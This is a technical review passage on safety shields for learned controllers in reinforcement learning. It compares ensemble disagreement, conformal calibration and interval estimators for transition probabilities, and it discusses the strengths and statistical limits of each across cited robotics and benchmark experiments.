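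In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) observed a similar failure in a simulated car. They trained a world model and an ensemble on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their predictions stayed similar. Disagreement remained below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside. Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". A confidence set based on the old drives would also have failed because the environment had changed, but detecting unfamiliar conditions is one of the main reasons for using an ensemble.

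### Tubes around five predictions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) require a plan to be safe according to every network in an ensemble. For each action the agent proposes, the program looks for a plan several steps long whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Each of five networks predicts where the plan would lead and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid. To get the next ellipsoid, the program carries the current one forward through the network's dynamics and adds the newly predicted uncertainty. The ellipsoids form a tube. All five tubes must stay within the safety limits and end in a region from which a simple, safe controller can take over.

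If no plan qualifies, the program continues with the previous one, which still leads to the safe region. Gronauer and colleagues argue that the agent therefore stays safe throughout training, as long as the tubes, or the space between them, always contain the real system's path. The tubes represent an ambiguity set, but no calculation shows how likely it is to contain the real system. The researchers call the assumption of an accurate model "very strong".

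As described, the ellipsoid for a single step extends only one standard deviation from the mean. With two state variables, as in the simplest task, such an ellipsoid contains 39% of a normal distribution. The five tubes add some protection, but not against an error that all five networks share.

The program started with 8,000 measurements from the safe controller, or less than three minutes of operation. In four simulated tasks with five seeds each, it generally had far fewer violations than five other learning methods. Larger ensembles had fewer violations on average, although each added network can also rule out useful actions. Adding a basic physical model with parameters off by 20% helped more. It cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero for a pendulum and nearly zero for a drone. The rate at which the program failed to find a plan was usually at most 2% of steps, but it reached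 about 39% in the worst case for a robot arm. After enough failures in a row, the program replaces the safety limits with penalties, and the safety argument no longer applies.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

A world model can make an unfamiliar danger look harmless. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data for a simulated car never included a certain hazard. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that hazard, the prediction showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the car to drive into the hazard.

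Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right. It gives each latent state z with disagreement u a safety margin:

margin = min( distance from known failures, κ × (threshold − u) )

The distance comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures, and κ is a scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure. The program then uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate the lowest margin the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If this value is too low after the proposed action, a fallback policy takes over, so the system can steer away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

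UNISafe measures disagreement between the networks with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The divergence is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, and ln 5, or about 1.6, for five equally wide predictions that don't overlap. UNISafe doesn't use the variance of the means because noisy data can make the means differ even in familiar situations.

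In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe clearly reduced failures, and its measure of disagreement caused much less stalling than the variance of the means. But its 20% failure rate is still high, and no theorem bounds it. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with held-out recordings, which limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed dangers. They also acknowledge that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations, and that an ensemble trained separately from the world model may not reflect that model's uncertainty.

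Cao and Bansal found that disagreement can also be too sensitive. In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, they altered the timing of the world model's predictions or delayed its images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures of the filters they tested, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies the worst-case calculation of a robust MDP to latent states. Its ambiguity set contains predictions close to the world model's but excludes those that lead to implausible latent states, since the worst case could otherwise be something that can't happen. On a real robot arm, a filter based on this set reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Because the set is centred on the world model's prediction, the protection depends on the set's size,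 which the designers choose using recorded data.

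## Can the uncertainty of a learned world model be calibrated?

Designers can compare a world model's uncertainty estimates with recorded outcomes and correct the estimates without knowing why the model errs. The usual method, conformal prediction, needs no prior and makes no assumptions about the network. It assumes that future errors will resemble the recorded ones, but using a shield can change the future errors.

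### Right on average, wrong near danger

Predicted violation probabilities are calibrated if they match how often violations occur. For example, when the model predicts 2%, a violation should follow about 2% of the time. An error bound, such as "the drone will stay within 0.4 metres of the predicted path", is calibrated at 95% if it holds 95% of the time.

A common measure for probabilities is the expected calibration error. A program groups similar predictions together and calculates

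the sum over all groups of (the group's share of the predictions) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) trained a collision predictor on simulated robot tasks with and without a penalty for poor calibration. The calibration error was 0.04 with the penalty and 0.14 without it. The predictor ranked situations by risk almost equally well in both cases, giving a random collision case a higher risk than a random harmless case 88% of the time with the penalty and 87% without it. A good ranking isn't enough for a shield that compares the predicted risk with a threshold, because the predicted value itself must be accurate.

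A model with a calibration error of zero can still be badly wrong in the few states that matter most. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk every time. Its calibration error is zero if harm occurs in 2% of all cases, even if the risk in those few states is much higher.

| | Predictions | Predicted risk | Violations | Observed risk | 95% error bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 9,800 | 2% | 100 | 1% | 96% |
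| Near a wall | 200 | 2% | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 2% | 95% |

Both the risk and the error bound are perfectly calibrated overall. But a shield with p = 5% would allow the action every time, including the 200 times near a wall, half of which end in a violation. Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem, if the designers thought of this grouping and had recorded enough violations in each group.

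### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose engineers have trained a world model for a drone and kept back 99 recorded flights that played no part in the training.

1. For each of these flights, a program predicts the path from the recorded actions and notes the largest error along the way.
2. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. To allow a miss rate of α, it picks the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest, say 0.4 metres.
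4. The shield surrounds each new predicted path with a tube of radius 0.4 metres and allows the plan only if the whole tube avoids the buildings.

The next flight stays inside its tube with probability at least 1 − α. If the new flight is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The network's quality affects only the width of the tube.

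The guarantee averages over the calibration flights as well as the next one, so the miss rate α is not an error budget δ. With 19 calibration flights and α = 5%, the radius is the largest of the 19 errors. The probability that it covers fewer than 95% of future flights is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. To be 95% confident that the radius covers at least 95% of them, the engineers would need 59 calibration flights, by the same calculation as in the slip example.

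*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to park a simulated car and a simulated tractor-trailer from camera images. It calibrated on 1,000 trajectories with α = 5%, so the 951st smallest error determined the width of the tubes. The shield allowed no violations in 288 trials, which puts the violation rate for this mix of tasks below about 1% with 95% confidence. Checking only the predicted path, without the tubes, led to violations in two of the three settings. Without a shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe.

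The theorem applies only to a single plan that the robot carries out without replanning, but in the trials the robot made a new plan every 0.2 seconds. One tractor-trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans. With a 5% miss rate for each plan, a union bound over all 127 exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The planner also picked each plan after examining thousands of candidates, which favours plans with overly optimistic predictions. The calibration data came from recordings of controllers that didn't choose their actions this way. The tubes also allow for errors in the predicted motion but not for errors in locating the obstacles.

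### Why a shield breaks the condition

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent flights with the same policy, model and conditions satisfy this. But when a shield intervenes, the drone brakes or turns where the recorded flights carried on, and it reaches states that rarely appear in the calibration data. Retraining is also a problem because the old errors came from the previous model. The program can recalculate them for the new model, but the recorded flights still reflect the old policy.

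In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how much a change of actions alone can affect coverage. Using a fixed world model and 192 recorded one-step movements of a real robot arm, they calibrated prediction sets on samples that favoured small movements and tested them on samples that favoured large ones, for which the model's errors were greater. When the samples did not differ, sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 90.2%. As the difference grew, coverage fell to 81.6%, then 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

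If the designers know how the policy has changed, they can correct for it by giving each calibration error the weight

(new frequency of the state / old frequency) × (new probability of the action / old probability)

Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old situations from new ones, and coverage in the hardest case rose from 55.0% to 90.9%. However, the 500 weighted samples were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 recovered some of this loss but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

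Reweighting works only if the old data contain every kind of situation the new policy produces. If no recorded flight includes emergency braking, there are no braking errors to reweight. The method also assumes the environment hasn't changed, and it covers single steps, not whole paths. The experiment resampled a fixed pool of movements, so it doesn't show how well the weights can be estimated when a real shield changes the agent's behaviour.

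*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the safety radius before each new policy is used, by enough to cover the largest shift in errors that the policy change could cause. This solves a circular problem, in which a policy must be calibrated before it is used but the calibration data come only from using it. The guarantee depends on a valid upper bound on the shift in errors.

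### Controlling the average online

Adaptive conformal inference gives up exchangeability and adjusts the error bound during operation. The program uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the past errors as its radius at step t, and then updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of α = 20% and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 4 percentage points, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 1 point. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. For any sequence of errors, however it arises, the share of misses after T steps differs from α by at most

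(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

For these settings, this is 17/T. Up to 37% of the steps may have been misses after 100 steps, and up to 21.7% after 1,000.

The limit holds after any number of steps, like a confidence sequence, but it applies only to the average miss rate, and a shield needs its bound to hold for the particular decision it is about to make. A robot arm could stay within the bound while it crosses an empty table and exceed it every time it passes a vase. A useless rule that sets an unlimited radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth would also have a miss rate of 20%.

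Good average coverage also doesn't ensure safe behaviour. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) adds the assumption that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that its error rate falls below the target if it stays cautious for long enough. The method also needs feedback after every step, which may be an actual crash if the method is predicting whether one will occur.

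In Cao and Bansal's slippery-road test, an ensemble's predictions agreed on the wrong speed. They built a filter that responds to observed errors instead of ensemble disagreement. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one inferred from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius, and the filter evaluates the next action by the least safe latent state it can find within that radius of the prediction. A fixed maximum radius, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything real.

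On the slippery road, the measured error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. In another test, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, or 480 runs in all. When they delayed the camera images, their filter rescued twice as many of the failed recordings as the next best filter.

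Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. For the real arm, with 30 calibration runs, it guarantees a share of at most 45% plus 17/T, and only with probability 75%. Stricter settings for the simulated arm gave a limit of 30% plus 17/T with probability 95%. Cao and Bansal state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee and that, if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions, filtering can break the exchangeability their theorem assumes. Because the filter reacts to errors that have already happened, it helps only if a harmless error comes before a dangerous one.

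### Imagined futures that return to familiar ground

A shield can get an earlier warning by checking how much the networks in an ensemble disagree about the simulated steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this disagreement reveals how far a long simulation has drifted from reality. They trained world models of the kind used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks, such as running and hopping, with five training runs per task and an ensemble of five networks. For each run, they simulated 50 steps from each of a set of familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then carried out the same actions in the actual task and compared the body positions.

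The prediction error grew with the length of the simulation for both kinds of starting state, but the disagreement between the networks didn't. From familiar states, it stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards situations that are common in the training data, regardless of what would really happen. The networks' predictions are similar there, so the disagreement fades while the error grows. The models also predicted higher rewards than the agents received.

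For a shield that simulates thirty steps, this would mean a simulated path into unfamiliar danger can turn into an ordinary, safe one after a few steps. A stricter disagreement threshold would help only in those first steps. Calibrating the error over the whole path, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids the problem for paths like the recorded ones, because it measures the drift directly.

The experiments didn't include a shield or measure violations, and they covered only one family of world models. The evidence for the attractor effect is qualitative and comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent states. The measurements of growing error and fading disagreement are stronger because they use 500 simulations for each task, model type and kind of starting state.

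### The cost of a latent state that hides an obstacle

Like further training, calibration can't restore information that the latent state has lost. Mootz and colleagues measured the effect of this loss in a maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. The ball's position and speed were available directly, but the block appeared only in the camera image. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, sorted similar latent states and actions into 900 cells, and measured the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to avoid accepting any of the recorded hazardous ones.

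They then trained a more precise filter on each of three kinds of latent state and used conformal prediction to limit the share of accepted hazards to 2%.

| Latent state | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
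| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accepted close to the target of 2% of hazards overall. But the filter using the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, so it was well calibrated on average but not near this particular danger. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other, this filter never distinguished the two. Calibrating on block hazards alone could reduce their acceptance rate to 2%, but the filter would then have to reject many more harmless actions that it cannot distinguish from hazardous ones.

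With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. That is still above the 2% limit, partly because the limit applies to each hazardous proposal and an episode can contain many. The limit also holds only for hazards like those in the random recordings, and a planner proposes different actions. The study used a single maze and a single world model. The overlap also depends on the number of groups of latent states, and doubling that number lowered it to 37% for the separate encoder and about 85% for the ordinary world model.

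### From predicted outcomes to the true environment

Engineers can calibrate an ensemble by scaling its spread until it covers the required share of held-out errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does the same with a single network's uncertainty estimate, so the estimate determines only the shape of the error set and held-out errors determine its size. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) points out that practical methods often overlook biases in the whole family of models under consideration. Calibration corrects this weakness because held-out errors can reveal such a bias even if all the networks share it.

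The calibrated set then covers the true environment's outcomes at the chosen rate, but only on average in situations like the recorded ones. It doesn't bound the transition probabilities. Suppose the drone has a 4% chance of hitting a building and otherwise ends up in a gusty or a calm cell. A set that contains only the gusty and calm cells covers 96% of outcomes, so it is valid at the 95% level even though it leaves out the crash. To enforce a violation threshold p with such sets alone, the designers need a miss rate α of at most p for the whole path. For p = 0.05%, this takes at least 1,999 held-out paths, and the guarantee still holds only on average over the calibration data.

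For the same reason, a conformal set can't simply replace the confidence set in a robust MDP. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the radius of their ambiguity set so that the set contains the next observed latent state with a stated probability. With a confidence set, a single failure probability δ covers every later step, whereas a conformal set calibrated for single steps has a new chance of missing the next state at each step.

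## How do the approaches compare when run on the same tasks?

Brorholt and colleagues came closest to comparing Bayesian and frequentist shields directly. They ran three estimators of the transition probabilities in the same learning loop. One builds intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, and another gives a point estimate. The third, their default, uses linearly updating intervals, which come from Bayesian statistics but aren't credible intervals.

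### Linearly updating intervals

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* proposed these intervals for learned MDPs in 2022. Each unknown transition starts with a prior interval, by default from 0.0001 to 0.9999. It also has a prior strength, by default 5 to 10, which is the number of imaginary trials behind that interval. After N real trials, k of which led to the state in question, each end of the interval moves towards the observed frequency:

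new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

Normally n is the upper strength, 10. If the observed frequency of some next state lies outside its interval, the data conflict with the prior, and the program uses the lower strength, 5, so that the data count for more. Both strengths then grow by N before the next batch.

Suppose 3 of 100 trials of an action end in a slip. The frequency, 3%, lies inside the prior interval, so the lower end becomes (10 × 0.0001 + 3)/110, or 2.7%, and the upper end becomes (10 × 0.9999 + 3)/110, or 11.8%. If 20 of the next 100 trials are slips, the new frequency, 20%, lies above this interval. The program therefore uses a strength of 105 instead of 110, and the interval becomes 11.2% to 15.8%.

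The update rule computes each new end of the interval with the earlier formula for a posterior mean, using the old end as the prior guess. The interval therefore shows how much the posterior mean depends on the choice of prior, but not how far the true probability may be from that mean. The prior's influence shrinks as 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough data the interval becomes narrower than the error it needs to cover.

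| Method | 3 slips in 100 trials | 300 slips in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly updating | 2.7% to 11.8% | 3.0% to 3.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 95% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 2.7% to 3.4% |
| Hoeffding, 95% | 0% to 16.6% | 1.6% to 4.4% |

If the true slip probability is 5% and the program processes all the trials in one batch, the upper end falls below the true value in about 0.6% of datasets after 100 trials, about 8% after 1,000 and about a third after 10,000. The estimate keeps improving with more trials, but the probability that the upper end understates the risk rises towards one half.

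The rule has no error budget either, so model size doesn't affect it. In the slip example, the upper end reaches 5% after 95 trials without a slip, whether the model has one unknown transition or a thousand. Clopper-Pearson needs 59 trials for one unknown transition and 194 for a thousand.

### Three estimators in one learning loop

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. They tested 21 configurations, with 100 runs of each, on five tasks:

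- In the aircraft task, the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In the antlion task, an ant walks around a predator and slips towards it more often the closer it gets.
- The sinkholes task has several goals and several holes.
- The crossroads task is the choice between two long roads described at the start.
- In the gravity task, the agent collects checkpoints near a well that may drag it in.

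By default, the threshold p is 5% and the program updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If no action meets the threshold, a fallback rule allows every action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Each type of interval can be used in a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst case within the intervals, or an optimistic one, which assumes the best.

On most tasks, the default shield (pessimistic, with linearly updating intervals) led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true MDP. In the gravity task, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 4.5% with the true-MDP shield, and about 4% with the default shield. However, the agent's reward was 8.3 with the default shield, compared with 19.9 with the true-MDP shield.

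The pessimistic Hoeffding shield's intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the whole run for it to apply the threshold. If 10,000 transitions share an error budget of 10%, reaching a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 2,440 trials of a single action. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the agent tries an action that often only along routes it uses constantly. With the other estimators, the shield usually needed only one or two updates to find actions that met the threshold, except in the aircraft task.

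No pessimistic shield gives much protection before the first update because, without data, nearly every action looks about equally dangerous and the fallback rule allows almost all of them. The first update can change the shield so much that the agent in effect faces a new environment, and in three tasks the reward fell temporarily after updates. An optimistic shield instead treats almost every action as safe until the data suggest otherwise.

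The violation counts during training also depend on the 5% of steps on which the agent ignores the shield. An episode of 100 steps has five such steps on average, and 99.4% of these episodes have at least one. The percentages for final policies don't include these random steps, because Brorholt and colleagues calculated them from the true MDP with a model checker.

### Why the aircraft shield missed its threshold

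In the aircraft task, the final policy under the default shield was unsafe in about 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% threshold. A short look-ahead didn't cause this, because episodes end after 20 steps and the result was the same for every look-ahead from 25 to 200 steps.

The more likely cause is the fallback rule, which doesn't enforce the threshold. Learning how the other plane moves takes a lot of data, so the shield relied on the fallback for most of the run, and the fallback kept the agent on the mediocre first route. Intervals with better coverage can't enforce the threshold while the shield is using the fallback. The pessimistic Hoeffding shield did hardly better, at 8.2%.

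The update schedule made a much larger difference. The table shows the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, with the reward in brackets.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% (14.9) | 9.7% (−10.7) | 5.4% (78.7) | 0.0% (−2.3) |
| 500 | 10.5% (15.0) | 11.0% (−10.5) | 4.1% (84.8) | 1.9% (3.0) |
| 1,000 | 8.3% (14.9) | 4.5% (5.3) | 3.6% (57.1) | 3.9% (8.3) |
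| 1,500 | 7.8% (14.8) | 3.7% (6.2) | 3.6% (54.4) | 3.5% (11.0) |
| 2,000 | 7.0% (14.7) | 4.0% (6.1) | 3.6% (57.9) | 8.2% (12.9) |

In the aircraft task, frequent updates made the final policy less safe, perhaps because the shield settled on a route when it had less data. In the gravity task, the most frequent updates gave the safest policy and the lowest reward. In the crossroads task, every update schedule gave the same result.

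The look-ahead mattered just as much in the gravity task. Lengthening it from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

### The same estimators without a shield

On six tasks, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* compared linearly updating intervals, Hoeffding intervals, a point estimate and the wider intervals of UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments again used 100 repetitions and a known transition graph. The program explored optimistically and regularly computed the policy with the best worst-case result under the current intervals, but it didn't shield a learning agent.

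Linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy on every task, although Hoeffding intervals were about as fast on some. The point estimate often predicted better performance than its policy achieved in the true environment. The interval methods' predictions were usually cautious.

Linearly updating intervals were usually cautious despite their poor coverage in large samples. This is possible because the worst-case calculation assumes that every transition probability is at the harmful end of its interval at once, which can make up for several intervals that miss the true value.

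UCRL2 was the slowest, but this is weak evidence about frequentist methods in general. Its margin comes from a bound on the total error across all next states, and the researchers applied it to each transition separately. On a chain of 30 states, this makes the margin roughly 29 times as wide as Hoeffding's, if the logarithmic terms are similar.

In another test, the researchers swapped the transition probabilities partway through a run and capped the prior strength so that old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely. With this cap, linearly updating intervals were the only method to reach optimal policies both before and after the change. The test left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee assumes that the probabilities stay fixed.

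Schnitzer and colleagues used several of these estimators to train policies for environments that vary, for example with the weather. They say linearly updating intervals are tighter in practice but not guaranteed to contain the true MDP. However, according to their appendix, they set the prior strength n to zero, which makes both ends of the interval equal k/N, the observed frequency. Their point estimate, which uses a uniform prior, is also k/N, so the two methods are identical as described.

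This didn't invalidate the certificates, because Schnitzer and colleagues used these estimates only to train policies. To certify a policy, they used separate environments and Wilson intervals with a continuity correction. The certified worst case was within about 1% of the true one on all six tasks. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which estimates how often a perception system produces each observation, uses Clopper-Pearson intervals instead because the Wilson interval's coverage is unreliable.

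The results also depended heavily on how the program searched for a policy. Schnitzer and colleagues compared policies computed from intervals with policies trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning. In a semi-autonomous vehicle task, the interval-based policy had a 78.5% probability of success in the worst sampled environment, compared with 0.02% for the gradient-trained policy.

On a short chain, the gradient-trained policy did better, needing 127 steps on average in the worst environment, compared with 485 for the interval-based method. The chain has two actions. One moves the agent forward with an unknown probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses each action half the time at random moves forward with probability 1/2 whatever q is, and needs 126 steps on average to make six forward moves in a row. The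 interval-based method can't randomize like this because it produces only deterministic policies.

### Shields computed from recorded data

Galesloot and colleagues tested shields on fixed datasets, where the agent can't explore. A baseline policy collects the data, and an algorithm then looks for a better policy. One algorithm, SPIBB, departs from the baseline only for actions that appear often enough in the data. Another, DUIPI, penalises actions with uncertain outcomes. The researchers ran each algorithm with and without a shield built on Hoeffding intervals, 1,000 times for each setting, on four tasks.

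With small datasets, the shielded versions generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared as datasets grew large. The advantage was clearest in a Pacman task with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

Statistics can explain only part of the advantage with small datasets. One task uses random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action, or about 800 transitions. With δ = 10%, Hoeffding's margin falls to 20 percentage points, the threshold in that task, only after 121 trials of an action. SPIBB may change the policy after four trials of an action, when the margin is still more than 100 points. At that stage, the shield can distinguish actions only by where they might lead, so most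 of the advantage comes from the known transition graph and the fallback rule.

More data can make such a shield less protective. In some tasks, the shielded baseline policy performed worse as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues explain that more data narrows the intervals, which lowers the worst-case risks and lets more actions pass the same fixed threshold. With little data, the wide intervals act like a stricter threshold.

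Average reward is only indirect evidence of safety. Unsafe states have negative rewards and all others have rewards of zero or more, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. But a policy with a positive average can still have a violation probability above the threshold.

### Separating the statistics from the rest of the shield

Five or six benchmarks can't test a guarantee meant to hold in every environment. The upper end of a linearly updating interval can be too low in a third of large datasets, but this leads to a wrong decision only if an action's risk is close to the threshold. A benchmark without such actions would not reveal the problem.

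Averages over runs can also hide failures. The 3.9% rate of unsafe episodes in the gravity task could mean that every final policy had a risk of 3.9%, or that one in ten had a risk of 39% and the rest had none. Some shields would have exceeded the 5% threshold only in the second case. To test δ, researchers would have to report the share of runs in which the shield allowed an action whose true risk was above p.

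None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing Bayesian or frequentist statistics. When Brorholt and colleagues replace linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding intervals, the interval width also changes, which affects how often the fallback rule applies, where the agent goes and what data it collects. Galesloot and colleagues compare a shield with no shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare confidence sets with point estimates, and Mitta and colleagues compare different priors within one Bayesian shield.

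A cleaner test would give both shields the same datasets, threshold and fallback rule, and change only the bound on each transition probability. If one shield used a Clopper-Pearson bound and the other used the 95% quantile of a uniform-prior posterior, the results would probably be almost identical, since the slip example requires 59 trials with the first and 58 with the second. An informative prior could produce a larger difference, but the test would then need to include environments that the prior describes badly.

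Differences among frequentist methods can be much larger. Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding's inequality differ by a factor of ten in the slip example. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* reports that its tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method with the same kind of guarantee. The improvement came partly from tighter confidence sequences and partly from better choices about where to sample. The tool ran in a simulator and could visit unsafe states freely, whereas an agent learning behind a shield cannot.
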